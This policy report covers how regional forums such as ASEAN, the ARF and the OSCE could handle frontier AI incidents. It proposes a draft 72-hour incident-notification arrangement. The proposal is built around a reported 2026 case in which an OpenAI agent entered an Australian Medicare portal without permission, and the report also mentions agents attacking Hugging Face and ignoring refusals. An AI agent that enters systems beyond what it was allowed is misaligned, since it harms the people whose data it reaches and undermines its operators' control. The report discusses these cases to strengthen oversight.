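When a frontier AI model enters a government's network without permission, that government usually has no authority over the company running the model and no record of what the model was told to do. In January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers brought up their dependence on outside companies with Japan. Many of them wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems", according to the Japanese minister quoted in The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*.

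Most states have no frontier AI activity of their own to report to a forum, but they can agree on what information they want from companies and who should receive it.

### What regional bodies have adopted

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that governments have mostly responded to AI with soft law, meaning commitments that no court can enforce, and that only a few states regularly take part in the main international work. Two European texts are the exceptions to the reliance on soft law.

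| Text | Date | Force | Severe risks or economic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | Binds states that ratify it | Human rights and democracy; severe risks only indirectly |
| EU AI Act | 2024; duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 | Binds companies that sell in the EU | Both, with specific duties on severe risks |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance | 2024, expanded 2025 | Voluntary | Mainly business use |
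| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Declared October 2025 | Voluntary | Safety, but mostly everyday harms |
| ASEAN digital ministers' Hanoi Declaration | January 2026 | Political commitment | Mainly economic use |
| African Union continental strategy | July 2024 | Political commitment | Mainly development |
| APEC AI Initiative | 2025, for 2026–2030 | Voluntary | Mainly economic use |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, Tianjin Declaration | September 2025 | Political commitment | Mainly development and equal access |

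The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI is open to countries outside Europe. The United States signed it in 2024 but isn't bound by it unless it ratifies. Parties have to assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they may leave out national security, and they have some choice in how they apply the convention to private companies. The convention would cover an AI agent that escaped its operators only for the harm it did to people's rights.

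The EU AI Act deals with severe risks much more directly. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act's code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for some other harms.

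Those reports go to authorities inside the EU, so they don't directly help the Indonesian or Australian government. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies have put on the European market, but several of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved internal models.

Among regional forums outside Europe, ASEAN has produced the most texts on AI. Its Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, listed them at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2026. In his speech, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026), he described ASEAN's 2024 guide as a baseline that balances AI's economic advantages against its risks. ASEAN expanded the guide in 2025 to cover generative AI and adopted a roadmap to help members apply it.

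In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on establishing the AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary, and the risks named in the declaration are misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders left its operating rules and funding to their ministers. Malaysia will host the secretariat, and its digital minister expects the network to work on training, safeguards and preparing regulators, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026).

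It is unclear whether the network exists yet. Tan (2026) wrote in *ASEAN’s New AI and Data Frameworks Push Connectivity to Intelligence* that the digital ministers had "officially established" it in Hanoi in January. But Kao said in July that it would be formally established "within this year", and it does not appear to have launched by late November. Kao runs the ASEAN Secretariat and spoke later, so his account is more likely to be right.

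Tan also describes a regional testing framework under which companies would use a single safety seal across the bloc, and says that Malaysia leads the network with the British and American AI Safety Institutes. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, so these details need confirmation. Less surprisingly, Tan says the Hanoi Declaration covers AI cooperation, resilient infrastructure and trust in cross-border data flows.

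On 15 November 2026, ASEAN's leaders backed a new declaration on AI, this one on helping small businesses to adopt it. ANI's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reports that it encourages voluntary frameworks, cybersecurity and human oversight, but its purpose is growth. Two days later, Japan's prime minister announced a Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership to address emerging risks, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). The partnership might matter more for frontier AI than the declaration, though few details are public.

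The African Union's strategy treats AI mainly as a means of development. It discusses risks such as bias, lost jobs and threats to security, but does not require developers to report anything. Natorski quotes references to AI's "transformative potential" and "exponential pace" in the Africa Declaration on AI, which followed in 2025. He finds the same ideas in texts from many bodies, which present AI as inevitable, as the start of a new era, and as both an opportunity and a danger. Almost any government can sign such a text, but it contains no instructions for an official dealing with an unusual intrusion.

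APEC's AI initiative begins with productivity and competitiveness. A forum that APEC held in Chengdu in July 2026 put the "secure development and deployment" of AI first among four priorities (APEC, 2026), and its statement called for collaboration on safety, according to MLex's *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026). Little of this appeared in the final text of the leaders' summit in November. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that China had been expected to press for AI regulation, but that the text merely commends APEC's efforts to advance the discussion. It describes AI as a point of contention between China and the United States.

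The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's leaders stressed in Tianjin that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. They also mentioned security and reliability, but in general terms.

No regional rule outside Europe requires a developer to tell a foreign government when its model has caused damage in that government's country. This is probably the most useful gap for a forum to work on.

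### Four functions a forum could take on

Natorski cites a survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for global AI bodies, for purposes including emergency response, joint research and enforcing restrictions. A regional forum with a handful of staff could take on four smaller functions. The staff numbers below are rough estimates.

| Function | Staff | Access | Law |
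|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | A duty desk in each country; one regional official to keep the list | The developer's account of what its system did | A duty on developers, by statute or contract |
| Shared testing | 15 to 30 engineers and language specialists at one or two host institutes | Ordinary paid access for basic tests; unreleased models for the most serious ones | Agreements with developers on secrecy and liability |
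| Common position towards developers | Two or three negotiators and a technical adviser | Members' existing contracts with AI companies | None for making requests; purchasing rules to back them up |
| Briefings by scientists | One organiser, and five or six scientists for a few days a year | Published research and, if possible, incident reports | Rules on conflicts of interest |

**Incident notification** is the most urgent of these. But a company that has caused an incident has good reasons to delay reporting it, and a voluntary forum cannot punish the delay. The Australian case below shows how much this matters.

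**Shared testing** would help countries that can't afford their own institute. The UK's AI Security Institute employs more than a hundred technical staff, a team that Laos or Papua New Guinea could not fund. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports on a study that found uneven institutional capacity across ASEAN, along with gaps in skills and cybersecurity.

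A regional team should start with tests that the large institutes are least likely to do well, such as checking whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will answer it in Khmer or Tagalog. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore, national institutes tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Such work needs native speakers and an ordinary paid account. The team could also test how an AI agent behaves inside a copy of a local hospital's booking system, which developers elsewhere are unlikely to have tried.

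Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid is much harder. Testers need specialist knowledge that governments often classify, and access to the model before its release, preferably with its usual safeguards switched off. A forum of rivals is a bad place for such tests because a good test of a dangerous capability can teach people how to use it. Members would do better to ask an institute that already has access for a summary of its results, though they would have to take those results partly on trust.

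A safety seal of the kind Tan describes could also do harm. A hospital manager who sees it may assume that the system was checked for every important danger, when the team checked only for rude answers in eleven languages. Developers also update their models frequently, so a result may describe a version that has since been replaced. A regional team should publish what it tested, on which version and when, rather than issue a pass.

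**A common position towards developers** would give small countries more bargaining power. Southeast Asia has more than 660 million people, and its governments buy from AI companies. They could put an identical clause in every public contract requiring the company to report any incident in the country, including those unrelated to the contract. Thailand's prime minister went further in November 2026 by proposing that ASEAN have its own AI strategy, without choosing sides between the superpowers, according to Thai PBS World's *PM presents Thailand’s vision for ASEAN*.

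The governments also compete with one another, which may be enough to make the idea fail. If a company offers one country a large data centre, its finance minister will be tempted to drop the clause, and the other governments will then have less reason to insist on it. The requests should therefore be easy for companies to grant, such as a telephone number that somebody answers at night, rather than a veto over new models, which is unrealistic. The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) would also be the wrong venue, because the United States and China are unlikely to join a bargaining position against their own companies. ASEAN or the African Union could negotiate without them.

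**Briefings by scientists** are the easiest to arrange. Scientists could spend an hour telling officials what has changed since the previous year, then take questions. They could draw on the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads and experts from many countries help to write, and on the scientific panel the UN now has. They would also explain what the findings mean for the region, such as how a new cyber capability affects ports that still run twenty-year-old software.

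Sceptics can reasonably object that officials have had plenty of briefings and little has come of them. Much of the best evidence also comes from AI companies, and scientists who know the newest models may work for these companies or depend on them for access. Organisers can ask speakers to declare such ties. They can also end each briefing by asking officials which item on the forum's work plan should change, so that the session produces at least one decision.

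### The OpenAI agent and the Australian portal

The Medicare incident of June 2026 is the best available test of a notification rule because the responsible Australian minister later released almost a hundred pages of emails and messages about it. The OpenAI agent was working on a task about medical spending, and the portal belonged to Services Australia, which runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which used those documents.

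| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 at most |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
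| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

The delay was 83 days when both dates are taken in the same time zone. The event is often dated 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, and counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the incident for up to 54 of those days. It found the incident only because it was searching old records in a review it began after its models attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. A notification rule can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed, and it could even discourage companies from looking, since they would have to report whatever they found. Searching is also expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over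 rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Shortening this part of the delay would require a separate duty to monitor agents while they run and to keep the logs.

A notification rule could have shortened the delay before OpenAI told Australia about the incident. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August but waited at least 29 days before writing to Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned to inform people even with partial information. Under a 72-hour limit, the email would have arrived by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier.

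The rule would need to say when the 72 hours begin. If they begin only when the company finishes its assessment, it could delay reporting by prolonging the assessment. Services Australia already had a legal duty to report data breaches, but an official audit found that it had reported 117 of 165 to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The 72 hours should therefore begin when somebody at the company has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

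The government was responsible for the last nine days, from the email to the prime minister's office. Nobody read the message for a day and a half, and a weekend passed before staff began to check whether the flaw was real. Australia's signals intelligence agency helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, but the call was set for five days later. A rule aimed at companies would have changed none of this, but a named duty desk on each side might have helped, because OpenAI would have known whom to call and the Australians could have confirmed within minutes that the message was genuine.

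A channel between governments would have done very little here, because neither the US nor Australia could pass on a warning until OpenAI had told one of them. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. In most cyber attacks, the victim notices something and asks another state about it, and existing contact networks were built for that situation. Here only OpenAI knew, so the company's duty to report mattered more than any channel between governments.

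### A draft arrangement for AI incidents

The ARF could adopt a voluntary text of about a page. Its participants would promise to ask developers on their territory to follow it, and to write it into their own law or contracts where they can.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system has entered, changed or disrupted a computer system in another participant's territory without permission, has copied itself there, or has caused or nearly caused death, serious injury or the loss of an essential service there. |
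| Contact | Each participant names a desk that answers at all hours. Each developer that takes part does the same. |
| Deadline | The developer notifies the affected participant within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, or within 24 hours if the system is still active or lives are at risk. The desk acknowledges the notice within 24 hours. |
| Content | What happened and when, in Coordinated Universal Time; which system is affected; whether the activity has stopped; what the developer has done; what it doesn't yet know; whom to call. |
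| Confidentiality | The notice goes only to the affected participants. Technical details of a flaw go only to those who have to repair it. Either side may publish once the flaw is repaired, or after 30 days. |
| Follow-up | The developer keeps its records for a year and sends a fuller report within 30 days. The forum publishes a yearly count of incidents, without names. |

The trigger depends on what the AI system did and doesn't require serious damage, because a rule limited to grave harm would have missed the Medicare breach, which Services Australia rated as low in impact. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, has this weakness for Australia. It requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and to send those reports to a state office in California. Low-impact cases are worth reporting because an agent that ignores a refusal on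 a statistics site might do the same on a hospital's network.

The trigger must also exclude routine contacts, or the desks will receive more reports than they can handle. The Australian government at first named three other public websites that OpenAI's models had contacted. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister said those contacts appeared to be normal use of public information. Under the draft, OpenAI would not have had to report them.

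Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief wanted the company to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. That restriction is understandable while a flaw remains unfixed, but a permanent one would let either side hide an embarrassing incident, so the draft sets a date after which both may speak publicly.

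In the Australian case, the draft would have required a notice by Saturday 15 August, and a duty desk would have seen it that day. If the agency had then taken about four days to act, as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline on 19 August instead of 15 September, 27 days earlier. The flaw would already have been open for two months.

### Secrets, duplication and absent developers

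A notice reveals to its recipient that a particular model can get into a particular kind of system, and it may also reveal to the company's rivals that its controls failed. Sending the notice only to the affected government limits who learns this, and a first notice doesn't need to explain how the access worked. The draft doesn't solve a harder case. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Washington might forbid the company to say so, for fear of revealing what the agent had seen or could do. The company would have to tell its own government first, which could then use the new US–China AI channel, so that channel would matter a great deal here.

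Governments with their own laws may see the arrangement as duplication. Australia was preparing AI legislation for 2027 even before the breach, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026), and it is now considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. If that passes, a regional text would add little for Australia but would do more for Cambodia or Fiji, whose laws a company in San Francisco might ignore. Companies could also benefit. OpenAI has already informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it would presumably prefer one form and a list of working addresses to a different procedure in each country. The forum should accept a copy of any report a company has filed elsewhere, if it contains the same facts.

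The objection that the main developers are missing is partly right. The ARF includes the American and Chinese governments, but companies can't be participants, and neither government is likely to impose a duty on them at the forum's request. A sponsor can ask the companies directly. At the Australian inquiry, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome compulsory reporting, and Anthropic's head of safeguards said that his company would already notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Pressure from angry parliamentarians may have influenced these statements, so the sponsor should ask for a signed commitment and a duty desk's phone number. Chinese developers have made no comparable public promise to the region, and an arrangement with only American companies would cover at most half of the problem.

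Developers won't be able to report some incidents, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose files the developer has published) and run it on a rented server without the developer knowing. A criminal who uses an agent to steal from a bank won't report it either. In these cases, governments still have to rely on the existing cyber contacts, who can at least ask the country hosting the server to disconnect it.

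Australia and Malaysia would be well placed to sponsor this. Australia has the experience, and Malaysia is to host ASEAN's AI Safety Network, which could maintain the list of desks once it has staff. They would also satisfy the ARF's co-chair rule, as they did for the workshop that led to its cyber directory.

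## Keeping the dialogue going when relations break down

A list of duty desks works only while governments keep it current and let their officials answer. Governments are less likely to do either when relations between two members break down, which is when the list matters most. The OSCE has faced this problem in an extreme form since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because both countries are members and either can block almost any decision.

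### Vetoes at the OSCE

After 2021, OSCE states went five years without approving an annual budget. The organisation received monthly allotments at the 2021 level while prices rose. Liechtenstein (2026) explains in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* that several governments were responsible. Russia objected mainly to the OSCE office that observes elections. Armenia and Azerbaijan used their vetoes in a dispute over the organisation's work on Nagorno-Karabakh, and in 2025 the United States demanded a budget cut of more than 10%.

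Even before the invasion, states often failed to agree on the budget on time. *OSCE Insights 2023* (Friesendorf and Kartsonaki, 2024), a collection of studies, reports that they had met the deadline only seven times since 2002.

Appointments have been just as difficult. Russia blocked Estonia's bid for the 2024 OSCE chair, and ministers settled on Malta only a month before its term began. They extended the terms of the four most senior officials by only nine months. In December 2025 ministers failed to agree on Cyprus as chair for 2027, on a budget or on any joint text. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, their one formal decision was to close the structures for the old Nagorno-Karabakh talks, as Armenia and Azerbaijan had both asked.

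Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE in 2026, won agreement on two budgets within a year. It also tried to settle the chairs for 2027 to 2029 as a package, with Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway as candidates. The OSCE still had no chair for 2027 when the ministers' meeting in Lugano closed on 4 December. The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, warned, "Without a chair, the organization is paralyzed" (Report, *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says*, 2026).

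Russia's most damaging veto came in March 2022, when it refused to renew the mandate of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine. The mission's hundreds of observers had been reporting on the fighting in the east since 2014.

### Why the cyber work survived

The OSCE's cyber working group and contact network kept operating through all this. The annual cyber conference took place in Łódź in October 2022. According to the OSCE, Poland's foreign minister, who chaired the organization that year, used it to call malicious cyber activity "an integral part of the Russian aggression against Ukraine".

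The rules help to explain the difference. Under consensus, any state can block a decision, and the default outcome then stands. The monitoring mission needed a new mandate every year, so Russia could end it by objecting once. States promised in 2013 to meet in the cyber group at least three times a year, with no end date. Closing the group would take a new decision, which any of its supporters could block.

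States have also had little new to veto because, as Pleil recounts, they decided in 2017 to stop adding cyber measures and concentrate on the 16 they had. A government can "adopt" one of these measures and write papers, send out questionnaires and organise workshops on it without needing a decision from the others. Pleil identified 26 adopters for 11 of the measures. Donors pay for much of the work, so it doesn't depend entirely on the regular budget.

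Friesendorf and Kartsonaki's *OSCE Insights* (2025) observes that the organisation found it easiest to run activities in relatively uncontested fields, such as counter-terrorism and border management. Cyber security is contested, as the speech in Łódź shows, so the rules and the separate money probably mattered more there. The work also requires little of participants; Russia, for example, concedes nothing by confirming a telephone number.

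The group has survived by giving up on progress. It has adopted no measure since 2016, and states have dropped their original aim of a glossary with agreed definitions. The war has also affected its meetings. In June 2025 the vast majority of states used one to express support for Ukraine's cyber security, according to the Polish government's *The first meeting of the OSCE Informal Working Group on Cyber/ICT Security* (2025). Their decision to do so is understandable, but it isn't an exchange with Russia.

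Attendance may be falling too. According to the OSCE, 63 people from 41 states attended the contacts' annual meeting in June 2026, compared with 86 from 51 states two years earlier. Politics could explain the drop, but so could tighter travel budgets.

The group also depends on the political level for its leadership, because the country chairing the OSCE appoints the group's head. Finland chose Poland's ambassador in May 2025. If 2027 begins without a chair, nobody will have clear authority to name a successor. A forum setting up an AI group could avoid this by letting the head stay on until members choose another.

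The main lesson for the AI contact measure is to adopt it without an expiry date and hold the tests every year unless participants agree to stop them. This matters even more in the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), where each new activity needs co-chairs and approval from ministers.

### The Vienna Document and the invasion of Ukraine

The Vienna Document is the successor to the Helsinki rules on military exercises. OSCE states agreed the first version in 1990 and the latest in 2011. It requires them to give 42 days' notice of any exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. They must also invite observers to exercises that involve at least 13,000 troops.

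The thresholds leave gaps. A state that orders a snap exercise, which surprises its own troops, has to give notice only when the exercise begins. A state can also divide a large exercise into smaller ones under separate commands to stay below the thresholds. In 2017 Belarus gave the size of its joint exercise with Russia as 12,700 troops, just below the level at which states must invite observers, and several NATO governments believed the true figure was far higher.

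A separate procedure covers "unusual" troop movements, whether or not they are part of an exercise. A worried state can ask for an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply doesn't satisfy the worried state, it can call a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all OSCE states. Ukraine took each of these steps in February 2022.

- *11 February.* Ukraine asks Russia to explain its forces near the border and in occupied Crimea.
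- *13 February.* The deadline passes without an answer, and Ukraine requests a meeting.
- *15 February.* The meeting takes place in Vienna. Russia stays away.
- *18 February.* All OSCE states are invited to a further meeting, and Russia again stays away. The American ambassador estimates that Russia has between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, around twenty times the threshold for giving notice of an exercise.
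- *24 February.* Russia invades.

Moscow maintained throughout that it could move troops on its own territory as it liked. Belarus, where Russian units had gathered for a joint exercise, was more forthcoming. On 14 February its defence minister assured his Ukrainian counterpart by telephone that Belarus posed no threat. Ten days later, Russian columns crossed from Belarus into Ukraine, heading for Kyiv.

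Like any CBMs, the measures could not stop a government that had decided to attack. Russia's silence was not even a clear warning, because Russia had also missed a meeting that Ukraine called under the same procedure in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. Governments learned more from satellite pictures and intelligence. The Belarusian reply is more troubling, because a reassuring answer can mislead people who would have been suspicious of silence.

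The procedure did put Russia's refusal on record before every other OSCE government, and Russia could not prevent that by staying away. An AI arrangement could borrow this feature. If a government didn't answer a serious query within 48 hours, the affected state could take the matter to all participants without asking anyone's permission.

The events of 2022 are much weaker evidence about accidents. A government planning an attack gains from keeping its victim uncertain, whereas one whose drone has strayed wants its neighbour to believe it was a mistake. This is a reason to expect better answers after an accident, but the record is mixed. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies have a hotline, yet India took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly, and Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it immediately. In February 2023 the United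 States shot down a Chinese balloon that Beijing said had blown off course, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Neither incident led to fighting. Embarrassment seems to have delayed one conversation, and anger the other. A forum can reduce the embarrassment. If a duty officer has a standard message and standing permission to send it, no minister has to decide urgently whether to admit a mistake.

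Arms control in Europe has largely broken down since the invasion, although states still apply parts of the Vienna Document selectively. At Lugano, Russia and Belarus declared that the conditions for discussing updating conventional arms control did not exist, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026). In the same statement, they called for respect for international law to prevent incidents at sea and in the air. They may have meant this mainly as a criticism of NATO, but a sponsor could use it as an opening.

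New subjects may not have to wait for an update. In the 2025 volume edited by Friesendorf and Kartsonaki, Nicolò Miotto of the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre argues that states could model measures on military AI on the existing provisions. For example, two neighbours could tell each other when they plan to hold exercises with AI-assisted tanks. His proposal covers only the kinds of weapon already in the document, so it leaves out warships and nuclear command systems.

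### How a linked dispute ended the Middle East talks

After the Madrid peace conference of 1991, the United States and Russia sponsored several sets of regional talks, including a working group on arms control and regional security. The group brought Israel together with the Palestinians and more than a dozen Arab states, most of which did not recognise Israel. Syria and Lebanon refused to come, and the sponsors did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya.

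The group made surprising progress from 1992 to 1994. Officials drafted measures on giving notice of military exercises, preventing incidents at sea and rescuing sailors. They set up a temporary communications network through The Hague, planned a permanent communications centre in Cairo, and discussed a regional security centre in Amman.

The obstacle was Israel's nuclear status. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, though it neither confirms nor denies this, and it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt wanted the working group to take up the issue promptly. Israel would discuss a zone free of such weapons only after peace with all its neighbours, including countries that were not at the talks. The dispute intensified before the treaty's review conference in spring 1995, where Egypt pressed for Israel to join. The group held no full session after December 1994,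 and its expert meetings ended in 1995.

The sponsors had already tried the obvious remedy of separating practical measures from long-term questions. It failed because Egypt did not regard the practical measures as neutral. They gave Israel the normal military contacts with Arab states that it wanted, without progress on the nuclear question. Egypt's main leverage was its ability to hold up the practical work. The wider peace process was also losing momentum, so a better design might only have delayed the end of the talks.

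A forum that separates technical from political work has to offer something to the side with the grievance, such as a fixed place on the agenda, a date for returning to the subject, or a study by experts both sides accept. In an AI dialogue, the grievance might be American limits on chip exports. China could reasonably ask why it should help the United States with incident reports while Washington restricts Chinese industry. A yearly session on access to technology, held by different officials, would not settle the complaint, but it would let China raise it outside the incident group.

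Work on some other subjects outlasted the arms control talks. The parallel group on water led to a desalination research centre, founded in Muscat in 1996. Israelis, Jordanians and Palestinians have taken part in it. Health officials from the same three societies set up a disease surveillance network in 2003. In 2009, a few months after a war in Gaza, they coordinated their response to swine flu. Water engineers and epidemiologists had practical reasons to keep talking, and their work gave no side a military advantage. Dialogue on biological risks is more likely to survive a crisis if doctors run the outbreak alerts and diplomats handle accusations about weapons separately.

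### Money and staff

The OSCE's 2026 budget of €123.1 million was 10.9% smaller than its 2021 budget. Austrian consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2021 and 2025, so the real loss for the secretariat in Vienna was probably closer to 30%. The OSCE said more than 100 of its approximately 2,000 staff had to leave. Italy's delegation to the OSCE put the cut in most areas at between 8% and 9.1%. Spreading the cuts this evenly is easy to defend to 57 governments, but it doesn't protect the most useful work.

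States agreed on another €123 million for 2027, with a temporary pay freeze, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). The organisation can at least plan a year ahead again.

Voluntary funding avoids the veto but makes the dialogue depend on individual donors, who could stop paying without a vote. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States paid for the contacts' meeting in June 2026, and Germany alone paid for a related cyber event that week. Eighteen countries have pledged more than €17 million to a separate reform fund, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna* (2025). That sum is useful but equals only about seven weeks of the regular budget.

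The United States is the least predictable donor. In 2025 it threatened to leave the OSCE, according to The Star's *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026), but it has stayed since winning the budget cut it wanted. In January 2026 it completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) and announced that it would leave 66 other international bodies. These include the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which matches donors with countries that want cyber training, and an Asian centre where governments share information about piracy. None of the eight main regional forums was on the list.

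The American departures will probably affect forums indirectly, by leaving less money for training and fewer places to meet American specialists. They may also make a regional contact list more useful. Now that the United States is outside the WHO, officials in Jakarta or Hanoi could use an ARF health directory to find out whom to call in Washington about an outbreak.

Smaller secretariats can absorb fewer losses than the OSCE. The ARF Unit has only a few people, so it can lose years of knowledge when one of them resigns. A sponsor can protect the AI directory cheaply by writing the procedures down and having two countries keep a copy of the list. It should also seek help from governments that are not allied with one another. Australia could run the tests, for instance, while Singapore provides a room and China pays for interpreters. This makes the directory harder to dismiss as one side's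 project, and if one country withdraws, the others have only a small gap to cover.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Example | What it kept going | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing states act as a group | OSCE Support Programme for Ukraine, from 2022 | Projects in Ukraine after Russia's veto | The rival is absent and distrusts the result |
| States decide without the offender | Council of Europe expelled Russia, March 2022 | The organisation's ability to act | Russians lost the protection of its human rights court |
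| Experts go on meeting | Arctic Council working groups, online with Russia from 2024 | Shared environmental research | No authority to make new political commitments |
| A neutral state hosts | Swiss OSCE chairmanship, 2026 | Two budgets | Ministers can still stay away |
| Technical and political items go to separate meetings | Middle East water centre, 1996 | Research and training | The side with a grievance loses leverage |

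A group of willing states can start quickly because it needs nobody else's consent. In the 2023 collection, Friesendorf and Kartsonaki summarise advice from Rick Fawn, who studied how the OSCE works around its consensus rule. Fawn favours more activities without consensus if necessary, but only as exceptions backed by a large majority. In December 2025, Russia's deputy foreign minister complained that the West had turned the OSCE into an instrument of "hybrid warfare and coercion", and frequent use of these exceptions would strengthen that complaint.

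Excluding an offending state is difficult. The OSCE's "consensus minus one" rule requires every other state to agree, and Belarus would presumably object on Russia's behalf. Exclusion also removes the rival whose presence justified the forum.

A better option is for states to consent in advance. Under the OSCE's 1991 Moscow Mechanism, a group of states can send experts to investigate human rights violations without a consensus decision, and states have used it to document Russian abuses in Ukraine. The ARF could agree now that any three participants may call an emergency meeting of AI or health experts. Governments may accept this while they don't know whether they will be calling such a meeting or be the subject of one.

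Contact between experts is the easiest kind to maintain. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members of the Arctic Council stopped attending its meetings, and nearly two years passed before its working groups officially met with Russia again. The council's founding declaration excludes military security, which probably made it easier to resume those meetings. A group on military AI would not have that advantage. Experts also lose influence if their ministers stop reading their reports, so their contact can preserve a dialogue for a few years but can't replace a political decision indefinitely.

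A neutral host gives states fewer excuses to stay away but does less to resolve their disagreements. Poland refused to admit Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, to the OSCE meeting in 2022. Switzerland guaranteed that he could travel to Lugano in 2026, but he stayed away, as did the American secretary of state. Russia has disputed Swiss neutrality since Switzerland adopted EU sanctions. The Swiss deserve some credit for the two budgets, but the end of the Nagorno-Karabakh dispute and the cut that Washington wanted had also removed two of the obstacles to agreement.

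A forum can sometimes continue by letting both sides object. The agenda for the OSCE's *1062nd Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* listed the "Russian war of aggression against Ukraine" and, as a separate item, the "special military operation", Moscow's name for the same war. Speeches under the two headings are unlikely to change anyone's mind, but the delegates could meet without first agreeing on what to call the war. The ARF could do the same when two participants disagree about who caused an AI incident.

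## Judging whether a regional dialogue has reduced risk

OSCE delegates have kept meeting through a war, but a finance ministry that pays for the meetings will want to know whether this dialogue has made anyone safer. An organiser can look for evidence at four levels: meetings held, outputs delivered, tools used in real incidents, and changes in how governments behave. The later levels matter more and are harder to observe.

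### Four levels of evidence

To count meetings, an organiser needs a calendar, the agendas and the attendance lists. The attendance lists matter because a calendar doesn't show whether junior embassy staff read out prepared statements or two heads of cyber agencies exchanged phone numbers. Frequent meetings can even be a bad sign, if governments keep meeting because they can't agree on anything else.

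Outputs are what a dialogue produces, such as a directory, a message form or an exercise report. To assess them, the organiser needs the documents and somebody independent to compare them with what governments promised. Pleil, who rates cyber measures mostly by their outputs, notes that concrete outputs such as named contacts are easier to monitor than measures that states carry out indirectly, for example through national training programmes. A score based on outputs therefore favours whatever is easy to count. For example, a directory listing every member would get full marks even if half the phone numbers no longer worked.

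For tools used in real incidents, such as hotlines, the organiser needs a record of calls and a count of the incidents in which somebody could have called. Without that count, a year with no calls could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the line, and a year with ten calls could mean growing confidence or just more incidents. Governments also tend to keep such calls secret, so the published cases probably understate the total.

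A regional dialogue is meant to change how governments act. For example, a defence minister might wait two days instead of accusing a neighbour immediately, or a health ministry might report a laboratory leak that it would once have hidden. The evidence for such changes consists of internal records, interviews, and the timing of military alerts and public statements. However, officials may remember showing more restraint than they did, and they may have held back for reasons unrelated to the dialogue, such as fear of sanctions.

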